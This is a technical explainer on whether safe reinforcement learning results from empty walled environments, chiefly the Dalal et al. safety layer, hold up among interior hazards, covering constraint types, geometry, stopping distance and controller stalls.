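# Do safe reinforcement learning results from simple walled environments carry over to environments full of hazards?

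## Constrained control, walls and hazards: the background

Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that learn a task by trial and error and must not do damage, either while they learn or afterwards. Researchers often introduce a new algorithm with experiments in a small simulated space, where, for example, a ball moves inside a box or a vehicle moves between two walls. The warehouses, roads and homes where people would like to use these algorithms have obstacles in the middle of them. Experiments can test, one algorithm at a time, whether results from the simple spaces hold up among obstacles, and the findings so far are mixed.

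In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a point moving on a plane, acts in an environment step by step. At each step it observes a state (such as its position and speed and the position of a target), chooses an action (such as a push to the left), and receives a numerical reward and the next state. It chooses actions using a policy, a function from states to actions or to probabilities over actions, which is now usually a neural network. An episode is a run from a starting state to a time limit or some other stopping event, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Training consists of running many episodes and adjusting the policy to increase the expected return. Nothing in this procedure stops the agent from damaging things on its way to the target.

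### A budget of cost, or a limit at every step

An obvious way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned rewards but incurred huge safety costs. With a weight of 5, it kept those costs down but never learned to earn any reward. A weight between the two may well work, but nobody can tell before training how safe the behaviour will be under a given weight.

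The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) avoids this by keeping the two quantities apart. A Markov decision process is the formal name for the arrangement of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities described above. The constrained version adds a second signal, the cost, which records unsafe events, and a cost limit *d*. The problem is then to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d,$$

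where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step *t*, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. A person chooses *d*. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this formalism as the common standard for the field and built Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot environments, around it. In their experiments an unsafe step costs 1 and any other step costs 0, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and *d* is 25. An agent may therefore spend 2.5 per cent of its time doing something unsafe and still count as satisfying the constraint.

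The limit applies to average cost, so the constraint can treat policies that behave very differently as equally safe. A policy that behaves perfectly in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth inside a forbidden area has an average cost of 25, the same as a policy that clips the edge of a forbidden area for 25 steps in every episode. Achiam and colleagues define the constraint on a discounted sum, in which later steps weigh less. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe step 300 steps into the episode counts for about a twentieth as much as one at the start, so the same limit *d* can mean rather different things in two papers.

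A budget is unsuitable for some requirements. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. One early release ruins the task, and good behaviour in other episodes does not make up for it. Such requirements call for a state-wise constraint, which must hold at every step: $c(s_t, a_t) \le w$ for all *t*, where *w* is the maximum cost allowed at any one step. Collision avoidance for cars also requires this type of constraint.

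The two kinds of constraint are mathematically related. If the cost is binary and the limit on its undiscounted sum is zero, the budget becomes a state-wise constraint, as *FISAR* (2020), a paper on training safe policies with a neural-network optimiser, explains. For limits above zero, the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) includes this inequality in its comparison of seven formulations. A limit of 0.01 therefore guarantees that an episode has at most a 1% chance of containing an unsafe step, but a limit of 25 puts no useful bound on that chance, which can't exceed 100% anyway.

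One reason not to set every limit to zero is that formulations requiring safety with probability one usually yield less reward, as Wachi and colleagues note. Another is that many algorithms adjust according to the gap between measured cost and the limit. Measured cost can never fall below zero, so if the limit is zero, an algorithm that relaxes only when it is under its limit would never relax.

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) uses "state-wise" to mean that the method aims to satisfy the constraint at each step in expectation, which is weaker than satisfying it in every episode. Zhao and colleagues divide the methods in their survey into those that guarantee safety only after training has converged and those that guarantee it during training, while the agent is still exploring.

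Three families of algorithm recur in this literature. Lagrangian methods penalize cost in the objective, with a weight that rises while cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from Achiam and colleagues, restricts each policy update to policies that it predicts will meet the limit. Action correction alters individual actions before they reach the environment, as in the safety layer that Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*.

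Wachi and colleagues classify CPO and the Lagrangian methods under a limit on expected cost, and the safety layer under constraints that must hold at every step with probability one. A comparison between these families therefore also compares different safety requirements. With a limit of 25, an average cost of 20 meets the requirement for a Lagrangian agent but is a serious failure for a safety layer.

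### The same room with and without a hazard

The safe set contains every position, or more generally every state, that violates no constraint. It is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, meaning that for any safe points *x* and *y* and any λ between 0 and 1, the point λ*x* + (1 − λ)*y* is also safe.

An empty square room is convex because the straight path between any two points in it stays inside the room. In a room one unit on each side, for example, an agent at (0.1, 0.5), near the left wall, can go straight to a target at (0.9, 0.5), near the right wall. Adding a single circular hazard inside the room, however small, makes the safe set non-convex. If the hazard has radius 0.2 and sits at the centre, the agent's start and the target are still safe, but their midpoint is inside the hazard.

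For a controller this changes the nature of the job. In the empty room "head for the target" is a safe instruction wherever the agent and the target are, as long as the agent can stop in time. A safety mechanism has only to deal with overshooting, sensor noise and the random moves of early training, all of which matter mainly near the outer edge. (Stopping in time is a real condition, since a heavy vehicle at full speed one step from the wall is in a safe position and still doomed. Dalal and colleagues leave a margin in front of each boundary for this reason.)

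With the disc in place, the agent has to go round it. The shortest safe route leaves the start at 30 degrees to the direct line, follows the edge of the disc and approaches the target from the side. It measures about 0.90 units against 0.80 for the direct line, so the detour adds little distance. It is harder for the agent to leave the direct line well before it reaches the disc and to pick a side. Left and right are equally good, but a policy that averages them can send the agent straight ahead into the hazard. This problem doesn't arise in the empty room, where the average of two safe destinations is also safe.

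Even with the disc there, however, many pairs of start and target have a clear line between them, so a policy that ignores the hazard will look safe in many of its episodes. How much the hazard matters also depends on the type of constraint. The hazards in Safety Gym are flat circles on the ground that do not physically block the agent, so driving across one only incurs cost. If the crossing takes ten steps and the budget is 25, cutting through once per episode is allowed and may well be the best policy. A state-wise constraint forbids this shortcut, so the agent has to find a route around the hazard.

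### Why the first tests are small

Researchers have good reasons to start with a simple walled environment, the most obvious being that larger benchmarks require so much computation. Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms in eighteen constrained environments with three random seeds each, using ten million steps per run for the two simpler robots and a hundred million for the four-legged one. Producing this set of baselines took 270 runs and nearly eleven billion simulated steps. They recommend a subset of six environments to researchers with limited computing power. Researchers who are still debugging a new algorithm need results much sooner than such a benchmark can provide them.

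A person can also inspect a small environment more easily. With a ball on a line, the state is just the ball's position, its velocity and the target's position, and a wrong action is visible at once. If obstacles change places every episode, no single picture shows what the policy has learned. In *safe-control-gym*, a benchmark suite for robot control, Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) follow older advice that a test problem should be complex enough to expose a controller's faults and simple enough for people to understand how controllers compare.

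Simple environments also make it easier to isolate one effect. Achiam and colleagues wanted experiments that were "easy to interpret", and their Circle task is simple but carefully designed. The agent earns reward for running in a wide circle, but the safe region is narrower than that circle, so the reward encourages the agent to cross the boundary. There is no physical wall, and the agent meets the boundary only through the cost signal. The paper confirms that an unconstrained algorithm trained on the same task violates the constraint. So if a constrained agent stays inside, the constraint mechanism must be responsible.

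Success in a simple walled environment shows that the mechanism works against a boundary of that shape. A result of zero violations depends on the region as well as the algorithm, because an agent that has learned to keep to the middle of a room is perfectly safe there but has learned nothing about routes around obstacles. The algorithm that performs best between walls may not perform best elsewhere. Failure in the walled environment is probably more informative than success, since a method that cannot keep a ball between two walls is unlikely to cope with twenty obstacles.

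Failures in a harder environment can have causes other than non-convexity. Safety Gym has hazards in the interior, but it also rearranges its layouts at the start of every episode and lets the agent perceive objects only through simulated sensors, including a form of lidar that detects what is around the robot. Any of these could cause an algorithm to do badly there. A single paper can also include both simple and hard environments. In the second task of Achiam and colleagues, Gather, the agent collects apples and avoids bombs, so CPO had already been tested on hazards of a sort in the paper that introduced it.

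### Retraining the algorithm or moving the policy

"Does it carry over?" can mean two different things, and the evidence for one is poor evidence for the other.

In algorithm transfer, researchers use the same algorithm in a new environment but train a new policy from scratch. When Ray and colleagues did this with CPO in Safety Gym, it failed to meet the cost limit in nearly all environments, while Lagrangian methods more or less met it. This was the reverse of what the 2017 paper had found. Because the agent trains in the new environment, it can run into the hazards and learn from them. If it still ends up unsafe, the problem is how the algorithm learns, or settings that suited only the old environment.

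In policy transfer, a finished policy moves to a new environment. Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study this with a vision-based obstacle-avoidance agent, which trains where mistakes matter little and must then keep satisfying its safety constraints in a more complex environment where mistakes matter a lot. This is closer to how people would want to use a robot. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) points out that an isolated training area would probably contain no people, although the robot must avoid people once it leaves. Similarly, a policy trained in an empty room has been trained without hazards. If its only inputs are its own location and its distances to the four walls, it cannot detect the hazardous disc in the middle, however good the algorithm that trained it.

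Transfer can involve one component rather than a whole policy. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) transfers a safety critic, a learned estimate of how dangerous an action is, and uses it to restrain an agent learning a new task. This still counts as policy transfer because the critic is applied to situations that differ from those it was trained on.

An algorithm can pass either test and fail the other. One that copes well with hazards after retraining may still produce a policy that, when trained in an empty room, drives into the first obstacle it meets. A cautious policy may still work in a slightly more cluttered space where its algorithm would never have learned anything useful. Layout randomisation, which places goals and hazards anew at the start of every episode, blurs the distinction a little, since a policy trained that way constantly faces unfamiliar arrangements. But the same generator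 produces the arrangements for training and testing, with the same kinds of object at the same density. Ray and colleagues did not set any layouts aside for testing, and they left the move from a sparse level of Safety Gym to a denser one for later work.

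## What a reference result claims: the safety layer in four walled tasks

A reference result is the result by which a paper first established its algorithm, in environments its authors chose. To find out whether such a result holds up among obstacles, a reader first has to work out exactly what it was, which usually takes more than the abstract. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues is a good case to practise on because the method fits on a page, the four test tasks are small, and the headline result is that the agent never hit a wall with the layer switched on.

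The motivating examples are machines such as a datacentre cooling unit, where temperatures and pressures must stay below set thresholds at all times, even while the agent is learning. Dalal and colleagues call such measurable quantities safety signals. They require $\bar{c}_i(s_t) \le C_i$ for every signal *i* at every step *t*, where $\bar{c}_i(s)$ is the signal's value in state *s* and $C_i$ is its upper limit. This is a state-wise constraint. An untrained agent cannot meet it without prior knowledge, because it learns that an action is dangerous only by taking it often enough for the bad consequences to register.

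### A model of a single step

That knowledge is a prediction of how the next action will change each signal:

$$\bar{c}_i(s') \approx \bar{c}_i(s) + g(s; w_i)^{\top} a,$$

where *a* is the action, *s′* is the next state, and *g* is a small neural network with weights $w_i$. The network takes the state and returns one number for each component of the action, an estimate of how strongly that component moves the signal. The prediction may depend on the state in a complicated way, but in the action it is a straight line.

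Dalal and colleagues deliberately restricted the model to be linear in the action. They first tried a network that took the state and the action together, but then had to run gradient descent at every step to find a safe action. This corrected unsafe actions, but it was slow and numerically sensitive, could stop at a local optimum, and needed a hand-tuned weight for every constraint.

To collect data for the linear model, they ran 1,000 episodes per task. In each, the agent started at a random location and took random actions until the time limit or the first violation. They then fit *g* once, by least squares, before reinforcement learning began. Ten hidden neurons were enough in all four tasks, and training the model further alongside the policy did not help.

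When the agent held one random action for a whole episode, instead of drawing a new one at each step, the network predicted the signal more accurately but the safety layer performed worse. A low prediction error therefore does not prove that the safety layer is good. Dalal and colleagues attribute the difference to how exploratory the data are.

### The smallest correction

At each step the policy proposes an action μ(*s*). The layer replaces it with the nearest action that keeps every predicted signal within its limit:

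$$a^* = \arg\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \mu(s)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar{c}_i(s) + g(s; w_i)^{\top} a \le C_i \ \text{ for all } i.$$

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Software can solve it iteratively, but Dalal and colleagues derived a formula for the solution by assuming that at most one constraint is active, meaning that at most one limit forces the action to change.

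The derivation is short. Attach a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ to each constraint and set the derivative of the resulting expression with respect to *a* to zero. This gives $a^* = \mu(s) - \sum_i \lambda_i\, g(s; w_i)$. If only one multiplier is above zero, its constraint must hold with equality, because otherwise the layer would be changing the action more than necessary. Substituting the first equation into that equality gives

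$$\lambda_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\bar{c}_i(s) + g_i^{\top}\mu(s) - C_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right), \qquad a^* = \mu(s) - \lambda_k\, g_k,$$

where $g_i$ is short for $g(s; w_i)$ and *k* is the constraint with the largest multiplier. The numerator is the predicted overshoot. If the model predicts no overshoot, every multiplier is zero and the action goes through unchanged.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a ball on a line is at 0.88, the upper limit is 0.90, *g* is 0.1, and the policy proposes +1. The predicted position is 0.98, an overshoot of 0.08. The multiplier is 0.08 / 0.01 = 8, the corrected action is 1 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the new predicted position is 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.90. The limit at the other end of the line has a negative numerator, so it does not affect the correction. If the ball were already at 0.93, the same formula would give a multiplier of 13 and an action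 of −0.3, which would bring the ball back to 0.90.

In this example, the safety layer changes every proposal above 0.2 to 0.2. A policy that proposes 0.3 ends up in the same place, with the same reward, as one that proposes 1, so the agent can't learn from the outcome that 0.3 was nearly right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. It distinguishes methods that treat the correction as part of the environment from methods that build it into the policy, and puts the safety layer in the second group. Aliasing harmed the second group more in the paper's experiments, although with suitable extra loss terms these methods could match or beat the others. The safety layer therefore affects both what the agent does and what it learns, and the rewards in a reference result reflect both effects.

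The formula depends on the one-constraint assumption, which can fail in a corner. Dalal and colleagues argue that when each obstacle has its own distance constraint, only one obstacle can be the closest, but a limit can be active without being the closest. Suppose the ball is at (0.88, 0.88) in a square room with walls at 1 and limits at 0.90, and the policy proposes (1, 1). Both coordinates need correcting, but the formula corrects only one. If it corrects the first, the action becomes (0.2, 1) and the ball moves to (0.90, 0.98), past one limit but still inside the room. If the policy proposes (1, 1) again, the layer corrects the second coordinate but not the first, and the ball reaches the wall at 1.00.

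Corners caused no trouble in the experiments. The paper also includes a rough test, in the simplest task, of merging two walls into one constraint by modelling the smaller of the two distances. The results were similar. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (2025) develops a related idea, approximating several constraints with a single one so that a formula is still available.

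### Four rooms with nothing in them

The tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the two Ball tasks, the agent steers a ball towards a moving target, and in the two Spaceship tasks, it flies a ship to a fixed target.

| Task | Safe region | What the action sets | Slack at each wall | Time limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-1D | interval from 0 to 1 | velocity | 0.1 | 30 s | up to 1 per step, by closeness to the target |
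| Ball-3D | cube with sides of length 1 | velocity | 0.1 | 30 s | as in Ball-1D |
| Spaceship-Corridor | strip between two parallel walls, 1 apart | thrust | 0.05 | 15 s | 1,000 at the target, otherwise 0 |
| Spaceship-Arena | diamond with four walls | thrust | 0.05 | 45 s | as in Spaceship-Corridor |

All four safe regions are convex because each is the intersection of the half-spaces that its walls leave safe. No task has a hazard in the interior.

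The slack is the distance between the limit the layer enforces and the real wall. In the Ball tasks the real region runs from 0 to 1 in each direction, and the layer tries to keep the ball between 0.1 and 0.9. Without this margin, a small error in the model would put the ball through the wall. If the true sensitivity in the worked example were 0.15 instead of 0.1, the corrected action would carry the ball to 0.91, which is past the limit but harmless because the wall is at 1.

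The Ball target jumps to a new random place every two seconds, and the agent sees only a noisy estimate of its position. The target always appears between 0.2 and 0.8 in each direction, well inside even the reduced region. Once the agent has learned where the reward is, it has no reason to go near a wall, so the constraint matters mainly while the policy is still bad. In the Circle task of Achiam and colleagues, by contrast, following the reward takes the agent across the boundary.

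The reward in the Ball tasks is $\max(0,\ 1 - 10\lVert x_B - x_T\rVert^2)$, where $x_B$ and $x_T$ are the positions of the ball and the target. It falls to zero once the two are about 0.32 apart. The region with positive reward covers up to 63% of the line in one dimension but at most about 13% of the cube in three, so reward is much harder to find in Ball-3D.

Another reason Spaceship is harder is that the ship has momentum. Its thrusters can only speed it up or slow it down, whereas the agent sets the ball's velocity directly and can stop or reverse it at the next action. The linear model has no term for momentum, so when *a* = 0 it predicts that the signal will stay the same. That is about right for the ball but wrong for a ship drifting towards a wall with its engines off. The quadratic program also doesn't limit the size of the action, while the thrusters accept only values between −1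 and 1, so a late correction may require more thrust than the engines can deliver. The slack of 0.05 is meant to start corrections a few steps before the ship's bow reaches the wall.

Any violation ends the episode. In Spaceship, the ship earns reward only at the target, so if it touches a wall first, it earns nothing and starts again far from the target.

### What the experiment compared and what it counted

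The learning algorithm is Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard method in which the policy network outputs an action directly instead of probabilities over actions. Dalal and colleagues ran it alone, with the safety layer, and with reward shaping, here a penalty for coming too close to a wall. The penalty was −1 in Ball and −1,000 in Spaceship. They tried six margins between 0.08 and 0.23 for the width of the penalised zone, with ten random seeds each, and used the best margin in each task for the comparison. After every training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

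With the safety layer, no episodes ended at a wall in any of the four tasks, across all ten seeds. With reward shaping, a substantial share did, whatever the margin, and the results showed no pattern that would help in choosing a good margin for a new task.

The safety layer also improved the rewards. Plain DDPG reached a reasonable return in Ball-1D, but only its better seeds did in Ball-3D. The safety layer reached the highest return in both tasks, and did so fastest. In Spaceship it was the only method that learned the task, while reward shaping produced heavily negative returns. Dalal and colleagues explain that because the region is closed, a ship that the layer keeps away from the walls goes on flying until it reaches the target by chance and gets a reward to learn from.

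If that is the mechanism, part of the gain comes from the termination rule. The layer would not have this advantage in an environment like Safety Gym, which assigns a cost to each violation and lets the episode continue.

In the reported count of zero violations, a violation means crossing the real wall, so a ball at 0.95 has broken the limit that the layer enforces and still counts as safe. The published counts come from evaluation episodes, which normally leave out the random noise that DDPG adds to its actions to explore during training. They are therefore not a direct record of training, although Dalal and colleagues also write that terminations never occurred with the layer in place. The counts also exclude the 1,000 random-action episodes used to train the layer's model, some of which presumably ended at a wall. Dalal and colleagues argue that operators of real systems often have such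 data already, and that a conservative backup controller takes over in those systems before anything breaks. That is reasonable for a cooling plant with years of records, but for a new robot somebody would have to produce the data.

The paper proves only that the formula solves the quadratic program if a solution exists and at most one constraint is active. It does not prove that the learned model is accurate enough for the solution to be safe, which has to be tested empirically. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares methods that offer safety guarantees by design. The safety layer's zero constraint violations, by contrast, were observed over a finite number of runs.

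Dalal and colleagues are fairly open about the limits of their result. They claim zero violations for "tasks where the agent is constrained to a confined region". They concede that zero violations may be unreachable in an arbitrary environment, where one action can have effects far in the future, so they consider only physical systems in which adjusting the action for one step or a few is enough. They add that with inertia this requires a reasonable amount of slack. They are less careful about obstacles. Their introduction mentions vehicles that must keep their distance from obstacles, and they defend the one-constraint assumption as reasonable for an agent that avoids obstacles, but the only obstacles in the four tasks are the outer walls.

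Later work has looked beyond short-term consequences. A walking robot that scuffs a foot may fall several steps later, when no single correction can save it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) keeps a one-constraint formula very like the one above but applies it to a learned estimate of whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay up over many future time steps. Looking 25 time steps ahead, or half a second, worked best when conditions differed from training. At 50, the estimate was harder to learn and tended to make the robot too cautious.

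### A checklist for other papers

The same questions apply to any reference result, and the answers determine what a later test has to change or hold fixed.

1. Constraint type: does the limit apply to an average or to every step, and during training or only afterwards? The wording can mislead. One of the formulations that Wachi and colleagues list defines a set of unsafe states but limits only the expected, discounted number of visits to them, which makes it a budget.

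2. Geometry: what shape is the safe set? *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) separates inclusion constraints, which keep the state inside a region, from exclusion constraints, which keep it out of an obstacle. The safety-layer tasks have only the first kind. It is worth sketching the region, because a name like "navigation" or "arena" gives no hint of what is in the middle.

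3. Dynamics: does the action set a velocity or a force, and how many steps does the agent need to stop? Compare that number with how far ahead the method predicts. The safety layer predicts one step.

4. Safety signal: what does the agent measure? The distance to a wall changes gradually and gives warning before contact, whereas a cost of 0 or 1 changes only when the damage is done. A method that needs the distance cannot run unchanged where only the binary cost is available.

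5. Prior data: what did the method have before learning began, and did anyone count the accidents that went into it? For its Safety Gym experiments, *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) uses 100,000 state-action pairs from a random policy, roughly half of them unsafe, which is cheap in a simulator and rather less so on hardware. Prior knowledge also decides what a method can promise. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) ties any guarantee to the knowledge available and the kind of uncertainty present, and Zhao and colleagues observe that guarantees weaken as methods assume less about the dynamics. They also doubt that the safety layer's own assumptions hold for most real systems.

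6. Slack: how far inside the real boundary does the method start to act, and how much room does that use up? In Spaceship-Corridor the two margins take 10% of the width. In Ball-1D they take 20% of the line, and in Ball-3D the reduced cube has only 51% of the volume of the full one. An empty room can spare that much space. Margins of the same width around scattered hazards might close the gaps between them.

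7. Metric: what counts as one violation, and in which episodes? Ending an episode at the first violation caps the count at one per episode, so the number says nothing about how long an agent would have stayed in danger.

8. Baselines: what did the method beat, and how hard did anyone try to make the alternatives work? Dalal and colleagues varied the margin for reward shaping but report only one size of penalty per domain. They set CPO aside as unsuitable, because it keeps constraints only in expectation, and ran no Lagrangian method. Nor did they test a hand-written rule. In Ball-1D, where the agent sets the velocity directly, "move back towards the centre whenever you are past 0.9 or below 0.1" might well have scored zero too.

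## Which assumptions hold beside a wall and fail among hazards

The safety layer kept every agent off the walls under conditions that are easy to meet in an empty room. Six of those conditions are doubtful when there are hazards. Some matter only for methods that correct single actions, but the ones about sensing affect nearly every safe reinforcement learning algorithm.

### One limit at a time

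The safety layer's formula assumes that at most one limit is active. For example, suppose two are active because the policy outputs (1, 1) and the predicted constraints are $a_1 \le 0.2$ and $0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2 \le 0.3$. The multipliers are 0.8 and 1.1, and the formula corrects only for the second constraint, which has the larger one. It returns (1, 1) − 1.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.34, 0.12), which meets the second limit exactly but violates the first because 0.34 exceeds 0.2. Solving the full quadratic program gives (0.2, 0.225), which satisfies both limits.

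The assumption also fails in the corner of an empty room, and slack may partly explain why Dalal and colleagues saw no trouble there. If a policy keeps pushing into the corner of a square room, the formula ends up correcting the two coordinates in turn. When each uncorrected step moves the ball a distance δ along each axis, neither coordinate goes more than δ past its limit, so a slack of 0.1 is enough whenever δ is below 0.1.

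In a corner of a cube, where three walls meet, slack only delays a violation by a policy that keeps pushing outward. If the ball can move back no faster than it moves forward, each step brings one coordinate back by at most δ while the other two advance by δ, so the ball eventually gets out, however wide the slack. Ball-3D had no violations, so presumably no policy pushed into such a corner for long, which makes sense given that the targets always appear well away from the walls.

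Perpendicular walls are also an easy case, because correcting for one wall leaves the prediction for the other unchanged. In a gap between two hazards, correcting for one can raise the prediction for the other. Suppose an agent proposes (0, 1), straight into the gap, with the constraints $0.8a_1 + 0.6a_2 \le 0.3$ and $-0.8a_1 + 0.6a_2 \le 0.3$. Both predictions are 0.6. Correcting for the first gives (−0.24, 0.82), which raises the second prediction to 0.68 and sends the agent towards the other hazard. The full program returns (0, 0.5), so the agent slows down without turning.

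The assumption that only one constraint is active at a time is a convenience, and a designer can avoid it by solving the optimization problem with all its constraints. *CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a quadrotor with five constraints on three torques. At most three independent constraints can be active at once, which leaves 26 combinations to check, and the solver picks the feasible solution closest to the proposed action. By the same count, twenty hazards in a plane would need 211 combinations, which still takes little computation. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) uses the closed formula, which allows only one active constraint.

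The alternative is to merge the constraints. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving, uses one combined cost signal, so there is never a second active constraint. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) replaces the smallest of *M* safety values $h_j$ with a smooth approximation, $-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_j e^{-\beta h_j}$. The approximation never exceeds the true minimum and falls short of it by at most $(\log M)/\beta$. With five obstacles and the paper's setting of β = 5, the shortfall can reach 0.32, on a scale where an obstacle's centre has the value −1 and its edge 0. The approximation therefore errs on the safe side, but it shrinks the usable space, most of all where several obstacles are about equally close.

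### No need for a detour

In an empty room, the smallest correction usually works well, because an agent that slows down at a wall can still turn back towards its target. The same correction can trap an agent when a hazard lies between it and its target. Suppose an agent that sets its own velocity heads straight for a disc, with the target directly behind it, and a full step covers 0.1. At 0.05 from the disc, the layer cuts the proposed action from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0), and the agent stops at the edge. From then on, the layer cancels the whole proposed action. It never adds a sideways push, because the smallest safe change to an action that points straight at the disc is to shorten it. The agent stays there until the episode ends, with no safety violations and no reward.

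An agent that arrives slightly off-centre gets round the hazard, but slowly. For example, if a disc of radius 0.2 is centred 0.4 from the target and the agent meets it 5 degrees off the centre line, the correction leaves the agent moving at about 6% of full speed.

Control theorists have studied such stalls in safety filters that use a control barrier function, a function of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The filter changes each action as little as possible while keeping this function from falling too fast, so it solves nearly the same quadratic program as the safety layer. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that the stalls the filter introduces lie only on the edge of the safe set. If the agent sets its velocity directly and the filter weights all directions equally, these stalls occur exactly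 where the proposed velocity points straight into the forbidden region. For a controller that heads straight for its target, this always happens at the point on a disc-shaped hazard's edge farthest from the target, but never at the wall of a convex room.

For systems in a plane, Mestres and colleagues also count the stalls. They assume a controller that would reach the target from any starting point without the filter. If the safe set is bounded, the number of stalls is even and may be zero. If the unsafe set is bounded, as an obstacle is, the number is odd, so there is at least one. Changing how quickly the filter lets the agent approach the edge does not change where the stalls occur.

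How much a stall matters depends on its stability. The head-on stall above is unstable, since a small nudge to either side sends the agent round the disc. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) give an example of a stable one in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. Their target is at (0, 0), and a disc of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3). The controller combines a barrier function with a separate condition for reaching the target. It corrects sideways error six times as strongly as error along the line to the target, so it pulls the agent back towards the centre line faster than the agent can move round the disc. Even an agent that starts at (4, 4), well clear of the disc, gets stuck against the top of the disc.

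Chen and colleagues tested whether training can remove stalls, using simulated agents in a plane with linear controllers. In a disc-shaped room, the untrained controller had two stalls, one of them stable, and after training it had none. So a controller that approaches its target on a curve can stall even in an empty convex room. When the agent had to stay outside a single circular obstacle, training turned a stable stall into an unstable one, which is the best result theoretically possible for these controllers. With five elliptical obstacles in a box, the untrained controller had three stable stalls and one unstable stall. After training, only unstable stalls remained, and the agent reached the target from every sampled starting point. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a non-convex obstacle where every controller of the type they study has a stable stall.

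Random noise in a learning agent's actions should free it from an unstable stall sooner or later. Learning to avoid the stall is harder because of action aliasing, since only sideways proposals change the outcome. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) notes more generally that a policy followed by a projection onto safe actions is not guaranteed to be optimal if training did not account for the projection. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025), which tests a barrier-function filter on walking robots, describes deadlock as a limitation of all safety filters that do not predict ahead. Usually a navigation layer keeps the controller away from places where it would get stuck, but a policy trained with a safety layer has to learn to avoid them itself.

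### Enough room to stop

A one-step prediction may come too late for an agent with momentum. The agent needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, where *v* is its speed and *a* its maximum deceleration. For example, at *v* = 0.5 and *a* = 1, the distance is 0.125, which is 2.5 times the slack of 0.05 in the Spaceship tasks. At this deceleration, the agent could stop within the slack only from speeds up to about 0.32.

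An agent also needs room to stop before a wall, but only its speed towards the wall counts. An agent flying at 0.5 at an angle of 20 degrees to a corridor wall approaches it at 0.17 and can cancel that motion within a distance of 0.015. It can fly parallel to the wall at any speed. If there is a hazard in the middle of the corridor, this safest direction can lead straight into it, and the agent needs the full 0.125 to stop or has to start turning early. A margin of 0.125 around every hazard would close all gaps narrower than 0.25.

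*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) points out that, to avoid a collision, an agent needs to plan no further ahead than the time it takes to stop completely. In the paper's example that time is 0.5, or ten steps if each step lasts 0.05. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a robot whose horizon is too short. It looks two squares ahead, so it can avoid a vat of acid beside it, but it steps onto a conveyor belt because it cannot tell that the belt leads to another vat. A longer horizon makes predictions less accurate, because errors in a learned model accumulate with each step. The paper's method therefore simulates a limited number of steps and uses a safety critic to estimate the danger after that.

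### A signal that gives warning

The safety layer learns from distances, but many hazard environments supply only a cost of 0 or 1. Suppose an agent is 0.12, then 0.08, then 0.04 from a hazard, and then inside it. The distances show the agent approaching for three steps before it enters, but the cost stays at 0 until the agent is inside, when it becomes 1.

A linear model trained on the binary cost would learn very little, because the cost stays the same in nearly every step, whatever the action, and least squares drives the estimated sensitivity *g* towards zero. Outside the hazard, the model predicts no danger and the layer leaves the action unchanged. Inside, the layer's formula divides by $\lVert g\rVert^2$, so a small *g* produces a very large correction. With a cost of 1, a limit of 0.5, *g* = 0.01 and a proposed action of +1, the layer returns −50, and the direction of that action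 depends mostly on noise in the fit.

A binary signal also gives little information about nearby states. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) compares binary and numerical signals and concludes that an agent cannot easily extrapolate safety beyond the states it has seen if the feedback is binary, even when the numerical signal is noisy and the binary one is not. A distance of 0.3 suggests that a step of 0.1 is harmless, but a cost of 0 is the same on open floor as it is right beside a hazard.

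*CRAX* (2026) has both binary costs for collisions with solid obstacles and costs that grow as the agent goes deeper into a hazard region. An agent can learn from the graded cost which way is out, but that cost is zero until the agent enters the region.

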